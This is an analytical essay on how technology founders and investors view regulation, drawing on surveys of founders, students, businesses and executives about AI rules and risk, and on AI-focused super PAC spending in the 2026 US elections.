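The researchers also asked everyone whether regulation of particular industries should increase, stay the same or decrease. They compared answers about three technological industries (drones, self-driving cars and internet companies' use of data) with answers about three others, which the article lists as finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. According to a note on the printed questionnaire, the survey did not include the oil and gas question, so the third of these may have been new medicines, which is also on the form. The researchers had not planned this comparison and added it after a reviewer's comment.

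On a scale where "increase" is 0, "stay the same" is 0.5 and "decrease" is 1, founders were 0.083 points more opposed than Democrats to regulation of the non-technological industries. If founders were protecting their own industry, the gap should have been wider for technology. It was wider by only 0.012, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

This result seems to contradict the wording experiment, in which founders were less hostile than ordinary Democrats to regulating finance and drugs. The choice of comparison group probably explains most of the contradiction. In the six-industry test, the researchers combined ordinary Democrats with Democratic donors, who support regulation far more strongly, so founders can be more opposed to regulation than the combined group's average and still less opposed than ordinary Democrats. Combining the two groups in the same way for the finance version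 of the wording experiment gives an average of about 1.86, compared with 2.11 for founders. On a 0-to-1 scale, that gap is 0.08, almost exactly what the researchers found across the non-technological industries.

The form of the question may matter too. People who pay little attention to politics tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and many ordinary Democrats also agreed with the survey's statement in favor of a minimal state. This habit would make them seem more hostile to regulation than they are, and would make their answers vary less between industries. It would not affect their answers to a question that asked them to choose between more regulation and less.

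The answers to the flower question fit both results, because the question was about prices. A person can think sellers should charge what buyers will pay and also think banks need supervision.

In their answers about the six industries, more founders wanted regulation to increase than to decrease, which the article barely discusses. Their average score was about 0.28 for the non-technological industries and 0.35 for the technological ones, where a score below 0.5 means that more wanted an increase. On average, the share wanting an increase exceeded the share wanting a decrease by about 43 percentage points for the non-technological industries and 30 points for the technological ones. Founders are therefore conservative on these industries only compared with Democrats, who wanted even more regulation. Much of the hostility to regulation in founders' overall score comes from the questions about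 firing workers and about Uber. However, drones and self-driving cars were new in 2017 and had few rules of their own, so a founder could want more regulation of them and still want very little.

### Is AI software or a hazardous industry?

Applying these answers to AI is an inference. A founder who thinks of an AI model as ordinary software would presumably answer as founders did about technology (2.89). One who thinks of it as a product that can seriously harm people who never bought it might answer more as they did about banks (2.11) and drugs (2.24). The technology score is at least 0.65 points from the other two, more than twice the largest gap between founders and ordinary Democrats on any version of the question. Whether founders see AI as software or as a hazardous industry may therefore matter as much as a general dislike of rules. That judgment depends partly on how dangerous they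 believe AI to be, so beliefs about risk could explain differences that values do not.

The drug industry is the closer comparison for prior-approval rules. Founders averaged 2.24, below the midpoint of 2.5, so they leaned toward disagreeing that regulation of that industry does more harm than good. Some may have been thinking of prices rather than approvals. A founder who accepts a long-established system for medicines might also still oppose a new one in their own field.

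### Computer science and biology students

If trust in markets draws people into the technology industry, they should already have that trust before they join. To test this, Broockman and colleagues conducted a survey in March 2018 of undergraduates at Stanford University, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. They emailed a random sample of 325 computer science majors, and 158 replied. The biology department also sent the survey to about 150 of its majors, and 76 replied. Comparing the two groups helps show whether the computer science majors' views are common among Stanford science students in general.

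| Measure | Technology founders | Computer science majors | Biology majors | College-educated Democrats in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribute, but don't regulate tightly | 60% | 57% | 39% | 34% |
| Oppose tight regulation, with or without redistribution | 79% | 63% | 45% | 37% |
| Support for regulation (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Florists' higher prices are fair | 96% | 94% | 81% | 48% |
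| Private-sector unions should have less influence | 76% | 26% | 20% | 39% |

On the four-way question about regulation and redistribution, computer science majors were almost as likely as founders, and much more likely than biology majors, to choose redistribution without tight regulation. They also agreed with founders about flower prices. The students could not have acquired these views by running a company, which is good evidence that founders hold at least part of their outlook before they start one.

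The match is less close than the figures of 57% and 60% suggest. Founders were more likely than students to reject both regulation and redistribution, and less likely to want both. On the full regulation scale, computer science majors were only about a third of the way from the biologists to the founders. The remaining gap could come from which graduates start companies, what they learn by running one, or what founders stand to lose.

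Students differed most clearly from founders on unions. Only about a quarter of computer science majors wanted private-sector unions to have less influence, compared with three quarters of founders. The researchers' explanation is that students have had little direct experience of unions. But founders also have different interests, since they have to negotiate with unions or keep them out. Founders' views on labor are among their most conservative, and this comparison suggests that many formed them after college.

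Doubt about government, however, was common among students in both subjects. On whether government runs social programs well, computer science majors averaged about 2.03 and biology majors 2.07. Both averages were slightly lower than the founders', although the paper places computer science majors between founders and the other groups. Whatever causes this skepticism among Stanford students is not specific to those who want to work in technology.

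Broockman and colleagues acknowledge that computer science students may already be thinking of their future interests. They reply that this would not explain why students who are likely to become rich want to tax the wealthy, or why they defend florists. The reply is fair, but it is less convincing for regulation, where a student's expected career and principles would lead to the same answer. They also accept that their evidence cannot establish cause. They could randomly assign a question about florists or Uber, but not a belief in markets or a stake in a company.

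The researchers do not claim that predispositions are all that matters, and they leave it to later research to find out how elites act when their industry's interests conflict with their values. Their own questionnaire included such a conflict: it asked about special tax breaks and varied whether the beneficiary was a technology company. A believer in free markets has reason to oppose special treatment for anyone, while a founder looking after the industry would make an exception for technology. In their pre-analysis plan, the researchers expected founders to support the tax breaks more when they went to technology companies, and wrote that this would show that self-interest or loyalty to the industry explains some of the founders' views. Neither the article nor its appendix reports the result.

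## What founders and investors say when asked about risky technology and AI rules

Founders' answers about banks and drug companies suggest that they judge regulation partly by how much harm an industry can do, but those questions didn't describe any particular danger. Garrett Johnson and Greg Ferenstein had already asked founders about products that might hurt someone, including self-driving cars and home genetic tests, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Entrepreneur Survey on Regulatory Threats to Emerging Technologies* (2017). The foundation, then called Lincoln Network, sponsored the survey with CALinnovates, a group that connects California's technology companies with policymakers. Ferenstein also worked on the academic survey of 2017, and both surveys drew their founders from Crunchbase.

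### Disclosure instead of prohibition

In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration stopped the genetic testing company 23andMe from telling new customers their genetic risk of disease. Officials worried about how people would react to results such as a gene linked to breast cancer. Seventy-two percent of the founders thought Congress should try to override the agency. When the question described a company that had to tell customers how uncertain the evidence was, 86% thought people should have access to the results.

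Founders gave similar answers about gig work. About 65% thought independent contracting was good for workers, and 80% thought workers should be allowed to become contractors if companies helped them understand the risks and wages to expect. Most founders also favored disclosure by colleges, with 84% supporting or leaning towards a Senate bill that would make colleges publish how their graduates fare.

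Johnson and Ferenstein conclude that founders broadly support rules that require transparency. They also report that founders were divided over whether the government could restrict or ban certain technologies, but give no figure. These findings are roughly what the values explanation predicts, and presumably few of the founders had a direct stake in genetic testing.

The evidence that founders resist bans is stronger than the evidence that they accept disclosure. The paired questions differ in more than the duty to inform. A founder could want customers to see their results but object to Congress overruling the FDA on a medical matter, and so answer the two versions differently without caring about disclosure. Someone could also doubt that contracting is good for workers but think workers should be free to choose it. Most founders wanted the 23andMe restriction lifted before anyone mentioned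 a warning, so they may have tolerated the warning without wanting it. A fairer test would let founders choose between a ban, a duty to disclose and no rule.

The sponsors meant the report to help the new Trump administration and Congress make policy that suited technology leaders, and Lincoln Network described its community as people who want to advance liberty. Johnson and Ferenstein call their sample representative but don't give its size, and they shortened the questions for publication. If only 50 founders answered, chance could move a percentage by up to 14 points, which is the difference between 72% and 86%.

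Some of the opinions were also poorly informed. For example, 76% of founders supported a plan to let government agencies profit from selling their radio frequencies, but most of those supporters admitted that they knew nothing about the policy. Many founders might answer a question about licensing AI models with just as little knowledge.

Disclosure protects customers who can read a warning and decline the product, but it does little for bystanders. The self-driving car is therefore closer to frontier AI than the genetic test is, because pedestrians bear some of the risk without having agreed to it. Even so, 73% of founders wanted the government to err on the side of innovation with self-driving cars. Johnson and Ferenstein describe the alternative as "being overly cautious", which is hard to choose because "overly" already implies a mistake. Founders also had a good reason to want speed,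 since human drivers kill people every year and delay leads to deaths too. But someone can accept that tradeoff for cars and still reject it for a technology that might kill everyone.

A large majority also wanted looser rules on drones. This seems to conflict with the academic survey, in which founders leaned towards more regulation of technological industries. But that result also covered internet companies' use of data, which may explain the difference.

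### What companies expect AI rules to cost

Later surveys did ask companies about AI rules, but mostly about how the rules would affect them. In October and November 2022, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, worked with national AI associations and start-up centers to survey 113 start-ups in six European countries about the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft. The act sets stricter requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as medical devices and employment.

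Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) reports that 51% of start-ups expected the Act to slow their AI development, about 16% expected a benefit, and about 12% were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI. The report's summary puts this last share at 16%. Start-ups could choose several answers, so the two figures may use different totals. Eighteen start-ups would be 13% of 142, the number printed beside the question, and 16% of the 113 companies.

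Of the 63 start-ups that estimated their costs under the Act, about half gave a figure within the range EU officials had assumed, €160,000 to €330,000, and roughly a fifth expected to pay more. But between a third and a half of the start-ups thought their product would count as high-risk, whereas the officials had assumed 5 to 15%. About a third had not looked into the Act before the survey, and the survey did not establish how well respondents understood it, so some may have feared duties that would not apply to them.

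One start-up in the report makes software for music and for hospitals. It was developing a system to warn doctors of dangerous pressure in a patient's brain, and medical law already required a certificate that would cost €300,000 to €400,000. Its representative said it was fair to regulate AI, but that the company was seriously considering dropping high-risk work and moving to the creative arts because it couldn't estimate how much the Act would add to its costs.

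The 15 venture capital firms in the survey were gloomier, and nearly three quarters of them expected the Act to make European AI start-ups less competitive. One investor advised start-ups to "fight against early regulation". Another welcomed a framework to protect citizens' security and fundamental rights, but thought this one would keep private money away from young companies. According to Science Business' *Sprawling AI Act may deprive European start-ups of investment*, funds that specialize in AI saw the Act as a useful discipline on the sector. Their knowledge of the field may also make it easier for them to pick companies that can comply.

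The reported results don't show whether start-ups or investors thought the Act would prevent harm. People can expect a rule to be expensive and still support it, as Benioff did when he campaigned for a tax on his own company.

The largest survey in the United States is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025), for which Teneo Research questioned 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees online in June 2025. Of these, 65% were worried that different states' laws on privacy, AI and technology would raise their compliance and litigation costs, up 14 points in a year. Respondents could agree or disagree with a statement about these costs, but were given no matching statement about what the laws might protect them from.

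Small changes in wording seem to affect the answers a great deal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported in 2024 that 86% of owners said proposed technology regulations would harm their ability to grow. In its 2025 report, 65% were worried that changing technology regulations could harm their business, up 11 points, which implies 54% in 2024. The two questions are about nearly the same thing, but the 2024 figures differ by 32 points.

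The Chamber also described to owners the rules that states were proposing or adopting, such as requirements to tell customers about the use of AI, assess its risks and have people oversee important decisions. Almost all owners (95%) expected some difficulty complying. But when asked how such rules would change their use of AI, only 21% said they would be less likely to use it, while 33% said it would become more expensive.

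These owners are mostly AI companies' customers. Among those that use AI, only 8% rely mainly or entirely on tools they build themselves. A coffee roaster who uses a chatbot for marketing has little reason to fear safety tests on the underlying model, unless the developer passes on the cost. The Chamber nevertheless uses the survey to argue against a patchwork of state laws, and cited it in testimony at a hearing on American leadership in emerging technologies, as TechInformed reports.

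Other business surveys measure attention to AI policy more than opinions of it. The employment law firm Littler found that 84% of 300 American business leaders expected changes in AI policy to affect their operations, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Policy Concerns Leapfrog DEI Worries in Survey of Executives* (2026). Executives would say yes whether they expected helpful federal preemption or dreaded a new state law.

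In a survey of venture investors by the data company PitchBook in the first half of 2025, 39% had regulatory concerns, down from 55% in the earlier round, according to Finextra. Foley's *Investor Insights* (2025), a law firm's summary of the survey, reports that 32 investors responded. If the earlier round was about as small, chance could easily produce a fall of that size.

### Opinions about catastrophe

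Testing the risk-belief explanation requires a different kind of question, and the best-known poll to ask one did not survey founders or investors as a group. In June 2023 the Yale management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld polled 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom, at a virtual summit that was open only to invited guests (Fortune, 2023). Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reports that 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8% said it could in five. The other 58% said that this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

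"Could potentially" doesn't specify a probability, so an executive who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly be among the 42%. There was also no option for someone who feared the danger in 30 years' time.

Sonnenfeld separately asked whether the potential catastrophe was overstated, and 58% said it was not. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% of them believed both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential catastrophe was not overstated. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, or they may not have thought about it for long. The poll took place only weeks after Sam Altman, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so the idea was in the news. The executives were also enthusiastic about the technology, and 87% said its opportunities were not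 overstated.

Egan reports no question about what governments should do. Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation* reports that about 200 heads of large companies answered a poll at another of Sonnenfeld's forums, and 85% favored stronger regulation of social media platforms. Presumably few of them had run such a platform. They may have thought social media harmful, or they may just not have minded regulation of other companies.

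No later Yale poll is known to have repeated the extinction question. In September 2025 Sonnenfeld's institute surveyed 70 executives in Washington, according to Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025). In *Behind closed doors, our top CEOs say Trump is bad for business* (2025), the organizers, Sonnenfeld and Henriques, describe the gathering as primarily Republican. The results in Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies* include only one AI question, whether American free-market capitalism could compete with China in the AI race, and 73% said yes.

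Reframe Venture, which promotes responsible investing, worked with two partners to survey 56 venture capitalists in several regions between September 2025 and February 2026. In *Pioneering VC Survey*, Fehlinger (2026) reports that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an ImpactAlpha article by the survey's research lead, reports that 84% were concerned that AI could disempower its human users. Only 14%, about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risks as good.

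Disempowerment here means that people who use AI lose some of their ability to think and act for themselves. Someone can worry about that and still think the idea of extinction is absurd. The investors also volunteered to take part. Reframe Venture invited all venture capitalists through its newsletter, hoping for 100 responses, and investors bored by the subject were unlikely to reply.

Their concern also fits their interests. In the same survey, 91% saw a significant opportunity in products that make AI safer or more accountable, such as tools for testing it. A law that required outside audits would create customers for those products. Respondents were more frustrated by uncertainty about what the rules would require than by the cost of compliance. A clear law would remove that uncertainty, but so would a guarantee that there would be no law.

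Institutions that invest in venture funds seem worried too. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that 75% of those surveyed in America and Europe regarded harms from data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk. Such investors often hold a wide range of assets, so damage to the wider economy can cost them more than a single start-up's failure.

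### The survey that is missing

| Survey | Who answered | Views on AI rules | Views on AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Technology founders, number not given | None on general-purpose AI | None |
| Hub France IA | 113 start-ups and 15 venture firms in Europe | Expected effects of the EU AI Act | None reported |
| Egan | 119 chief executives, many from large companies | None reported | Whether and when AI could destroy humanity |
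| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 3,870 small American businesses | Worries about cost and state laws | None reported |
| Fehlinger | 56 venture capitalists who volunteered | Frustration with uncertain rules | Harm to users only |

None of these surveys asked a random sample of founders about frontier AI rules, and we found no published survey that did. Trade associations can therefore claim founders' support with little risk of contradiction. In June 2025, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2025) wrote to the Senate majority leader on behalf of investors "and the entrepreneurs they support" to endorse a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. The letter establishes the association's position, but we don't know how many entrepreneurs share it.

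Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, in *The People Have Spoken*, analyzed what venture firms, technology companies and others told the White House about AI policy in 2025. Those submissions are more detailed than poll answers, but organizations choose whether to submit, and those that do are trying to persuade.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) offers a better model for a survey of founders. The survey asked elected officials in American towns and counties about AI's likely effects separately from the policies they wanted. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar harms, but Democrats supported more regulation. A survey of founders would need to check whether those who expect similar harms also want similar rules.

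Hatz and colleagues also repeated their questions after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Predispositions are unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

Researchers could again draw a random sample of founders from Crunchbase, using a current list. If 16% replied, as in 2017, they would need to send about 3,750 invitations to get 600 answers. They should invite extra founders who have sold their companies, since the 2017 survey had too few. With 200 of them and 200 current owners, researchers could distinguish a gap of about ten points from chance. Venture capitalists would need a separate sample. The heads of frontier laboratories are too few for a survey and too easy to identify. Anonymity matters for everyone else too. At the 2025 Yale meeting, executives were guarded about the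 president's policies when asked directly and much more critical in the anonymous poll.

The questionnaire should ask respondents for the probability of a defined catastrophe by a certain year, and then whether a particular rule would reduce that probability. It should describe each rule concretely, from publishing a safety plan to obtaining a licence before release, and always offer the option of no new rule. A question on preemption would have to state what federal law, if any, would replace the state laws.

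To measure self-interest, the researchers could tell a random half of the founders that a licensing rule would cover only developers of models above 10^26 operations, and the other half that it would cover companies like their own. The two halves would have similar values and fears on average, so a large difference in support would suggest that self-interest affected their answers. Some founders might oppose the licence even when it exempted their company and they thought catastrophe likely. Their answer on whether the licence would reduce the danger would show whether they doubted that it would work or objected to it on principle.

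## Where founders' and investors' campaign money goes

Donation records, unlike survey answers, show what founders and investors will spend money on. Much of this spending is public because American campaigns must report the name, employer and occupation of anyone who gives them more than $200.

Dollar totals mostly reflect what a few very rich people want, and the records show little about the many founders who give small sums or none. In the 2026 elections a person could give a candidate for Congress at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. A person can give any amount to a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. If all 8,499 people in Broockman and colleagues' random sample from Crunchbase had each given one candidate the maximum, the total would have been about $59 million. Elon Musk alone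 gave more than $445 million, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

A gift to a party is also weak evidence of a donor's view of AI rules, because parties have positions on taxes, immigration and much else. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Musk spent roughly $224 million in the 2026 cycle to support Republicans in Texas. He did so even though he and President Trump disagreed about regulating AI, perhaps because he cared more about other issues. Gifts to committees that exist to influence AI policy are better evidence, although some of the committees' money comes through nonprofits that need not name their donors.

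### Who moved to Trump in 2024

Technology money leaned Democratic in 2016. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, pledged $20 million that year to help defeat Trump. The investor Peter Thiel, the best-known technology donor on the other side, gave $1.25 million. Moskovitz was probably the more typical of the two, since most founders in the 2017 survey had supported Clinton.

Industry leaders often opposed Trump in his first term, especially on immigration, because their companies recruit worldwide. Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, recalls that Google's chief executive and one of its founders joined employees who walked out over his immigration restrictions. When thousands of people marched against Trump in San Jose in April 2025, no technology executives were seen there.

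Several prominent founders and investors came to support Donald Trump in the 2024 campaign. Elon Musk was the campaign's biggest donor, and the investor David Sacks raised money for Trump and became his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, explained their choice on their podcast in July 2024. They objected to the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency companies, its approach to AI, and its proposal to tax people worth more than $100 million on gains in shares they had not sold.

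The tax objection is consistent with founders' support for income taxes in the 2017 survey, since a founder can accept a higher tax on salary and still oppose an annual tax on unsold shares. The two investors argued that the tax would make start-ups unworkable, and they would presumably have had to pay it themselves. Their firm also invests in cryptocurrency and AI, so each of their stated reasons could reflect principle, financial interest or both.

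Mark Zuckerberg's reasons look different. According to Riccardi, he began to praise Trump after Trump threatened to imprison him over money he had steered to local election offices in 2020. He later gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Because that gift came after the election and couldn't affect the result, it is better evidence that he wanted good relations with the winner than of political conviction.

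It is much less clear whether founders as a group moved. Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, voted 68% to 28% for Kamala Harris in 2024. The county swung eight points toward Trump, the same as California as a whole, so its voters did not turn right more than the rest of the state. Lenny Siegel, a former mayor of Mountain View and a longtime liberal activist, told Riccardi that the shift involved "a handful of people who've gotten the attention". But founders make up so little of the county's electorate that they could have moved a long way without noticeably changing its totals.

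A researcher could match a list of founders with federal donation records and follow the same people from 2016 to 2024. They would have to count donors as well as dollars. If 100 founders each gave $1,000 to Democrats and one gave $10 million to Republicans, Republicans would receive about 99% of the money from about 1% of the donors. The count would still leave out founders who gave nothing, and some founders may have changed their minds without changing their donations.

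The biggest donors supported different parties. In the 2026 cycle, Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. The Straits Times reports the same figure for Michael Bloomberg's donations in support of Democrats. Bloomberg founded a company that sells financial data and software, so whether technology founders' money leaned Republican, excluding Musk's, depends partly on whether he counts as a technology founder.

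### Leading the Future

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favors light national AI rules that would override state laws. In its press release, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead*). Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Smaller backers included the AI company Perplexity and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway.

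Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry and its investors put $133 million into the 2024 congressional races. Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against a few critics, including $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. One of Leading the Future's strategists also works for Fairshake, and Andreessen and Horowitz are among the largest donors to both. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Fairshake spent $2.3 million in 2024 to help Laurie Buckhout's opponent win a House seat in North Carolina, but that in 2026 Leading the Future announced half a million dollars of advertising for Buckhout. Donors to both groups are choosing candidates by issue, with little loyalty to a person or party.

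Leading the Future has one arm for Republicans, American Mission, and one for Democrats, Think Big. Pro-AI groups overall spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats, according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*. Supporting both parties makes sense because members of Congress don't divide neatly by party on AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member's record and found that the two parties' averages were close on AI safety and on regulation, and far apart only on data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

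The advertisements often left AI out, so voters who liked them were not necessarily expressing an opinion about it. In Texas, American Mission praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. A super PAC on the side of Public First, the rival network, similarly promoted another Texas Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, as "Trump endorsed" and "strong on border security", according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *The AI candidates for Congress*.

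### Public First and Anthropic's restricted money

The Public First network wants stricter safeguards on AI. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. Carson said that Leading the Future's attempt to repeat the crypto campaign had forced his side to respond. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network, and journalists often describe Public First as Anthropic's answer to OpenAI. But Anthropic gave the money on condition that none of it goes toward influencing an election.

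For two months after Anthropic gave the first $20 million, almost everyone assumed it was paying for campaign advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed the restriction on using the money to influence elections only when asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic (2026) stated the restriction openly in July, when it gave the second $20 million.

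Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, and Anthropic had given only once by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Other donors had therefore given at least three quarters of the money. Scripps News puts Anthropic's share at half, apparently by comparing both of its gifts with a total that included only the first. Including the second gift in the total brings Anthropic's share to at most 40%.

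The restricted money may still have helped the network's election campaigns. Tax rules don't allow this kind of nonprofit to make electoral politics its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that electoral politics must make up less than half of its spending. Every dollar Anthropic gives for public education therefore lets the nonprofit spend roughly one more dollar of other donors' money on elections. Public education can also be hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. An advertisement like this doesn't necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules.

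It is harder to establish who did pay for the election campaigns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). In April, Transformer could not find out who had funded the $3.48 million that the allied super PACs had spent by then. Some of the donors may be founders, but others may be researchers or philanthropists who have never started a company.

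Other technology money went through separate channels. Meta announced $65 million for two super PACs that focus on state elections. Anthropic's employees can each give up to $5,000 a year to AnthroPAC, a conventional PAC that donates to candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a New York state assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, and ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

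Democratic voters were angry about Trump's deportations, and Think Big's commercials attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores replied that he had left the company because of its work for the agency. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

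Leading the Future kept a candidate experienced in writing AI legislation out of Congress, but it did not replace him with an opponent of regulation. It may have hoped mainly to frighten other politicians, since a state legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague has a reason to avoid AI legislation. But the campaign also helped the other side raise money. Public First Action collected $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary, and its organizers attributed the surge to anger at attacks on candidates who favor regulation.

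### Why the win rates say little about influence

Both networks claimed success in November. The table uses totals that Bloomberg News published within days of the election, in a report carried by NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending in the 2026 cycle | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
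| Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates backed who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

Two of Leading the Future's 48 races, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, had no declared winner when Bloomberg counted. The group's final total is therefore between 41 and 43 wins, or at most 90% of its races.

Stan cites a tracker by the writer Molly White that puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks' own totals add up to $117 million, but those may include state races and issue advertisements.

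A group can have a high win rate without changing any results. One that backs 40 candidates in safe seats and 8 in toss-up races should expect 44 winners, a rate of 92%, even if it has no influence. Leading the Future put much of its general-election money into safe seats, and Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Fairshake also backed winners in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000 in 2024, a rate of 85%, but politicians feared it because of the critics it had helped to defeat.

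Counting seats also ignores how much was spent on each. White's *Election results* covers 88 seats where crypto and AI super PACs spent money in the primaries. The PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of their dollars were spent on the winning side. Leading the Future's 85% figure leaves out its largest single effort, which was opposing Bores, because it covers only candidates the group supported.

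Primaries are a better place to see whether campaign money matters, because voters often know little about the candidates and can't rely on party labels. But a super PAC may choose a candidate who is already ahead, so a fair test would compare each result with a forecast made before the super PAC spent money.

The general election was also a poor test because Republicans lost almost everywhere. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Two other Republicans backed by American Mission, Aaron Flint in Montana and Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. So did several Republicans backed by Public First. Voters were angry about the cost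 of living and the war in Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

Newsweek reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "AI boosters" on its scale, and counts the AI industry among the night's losers. That number means little without the share of boosters among the House Republicans who kept their seats. Ohio is a clearer example of how much the national mood matters. The crypto industry spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown in 2024, when he lost, and $64 million to keep him out of the Senate in 2026, when he won.

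Donors want votes in Congress, but the winners they back don't always provide them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, has called for "federal guardrails". Public First's winning candidates have clearer records, including Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's.

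But Leading the Future may need less from the candidates it helps elect than Public First does. A new federal law has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so a few well-placed members can block or weaken it. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. For a donor who wants few rules, access to a cautious senator in a safe seat may be more useful than winning a close race. But a donor who wants a national law to replace state laws also needs those 60 votes.

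### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but they never gave the second half. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had caused. The New York Times obtained the message and reported the story on September 30 (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

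OpenAI employees had criticized the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, though Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his retreat to their pressure. Ten days before his message, OpenAI had said publicly that no outside political group spoke for the company. In July, some employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded to oppose groups like Leading the Future.

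Bloomberg gives a slightly different order of events, in which Brockman backed out after the Bores race, amid protests from staff. Neither account suggests that he had changed his mind about AI rules. He had told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions, but his message in June was about the effect on his colleagues. A company that competes for scarce researchers has good reason to avoid offending them, so his withdrawal is evidence that the donation caused him problems at work.

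Miller and colleagues report that the Brockmans gave $50 million in the 2026 cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns, but don't say how the money was divided. If that sum excludes the cancelled pledge, about half of it went to recipients other than Leading the Future, which would mean that Brockman pulled back from that super PAC but not from political giving in general.

Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October, less than a month before an election that the Democrats won decisively. He began a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and the party. As an investor, he may have wanted good relations with the next majority, but as a Democrat he may also have disliked what the group was doing.

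### Rivals in the same business

Andreessen and Horowitz's donations fit all three explanations. They have opposed regulation in several fields, which suggests a lasting distrust of it, but they also own stakes in those fields, and the network they fund treats fears of AI as an obstacle to progress. Broockman and colleagues separated values from interests by asking founders about florists' prices, in which the founders had little at stake. Campaign donations almost always concern industries in which the donor has something to lose, so they can't show what the same person would do without a stake.

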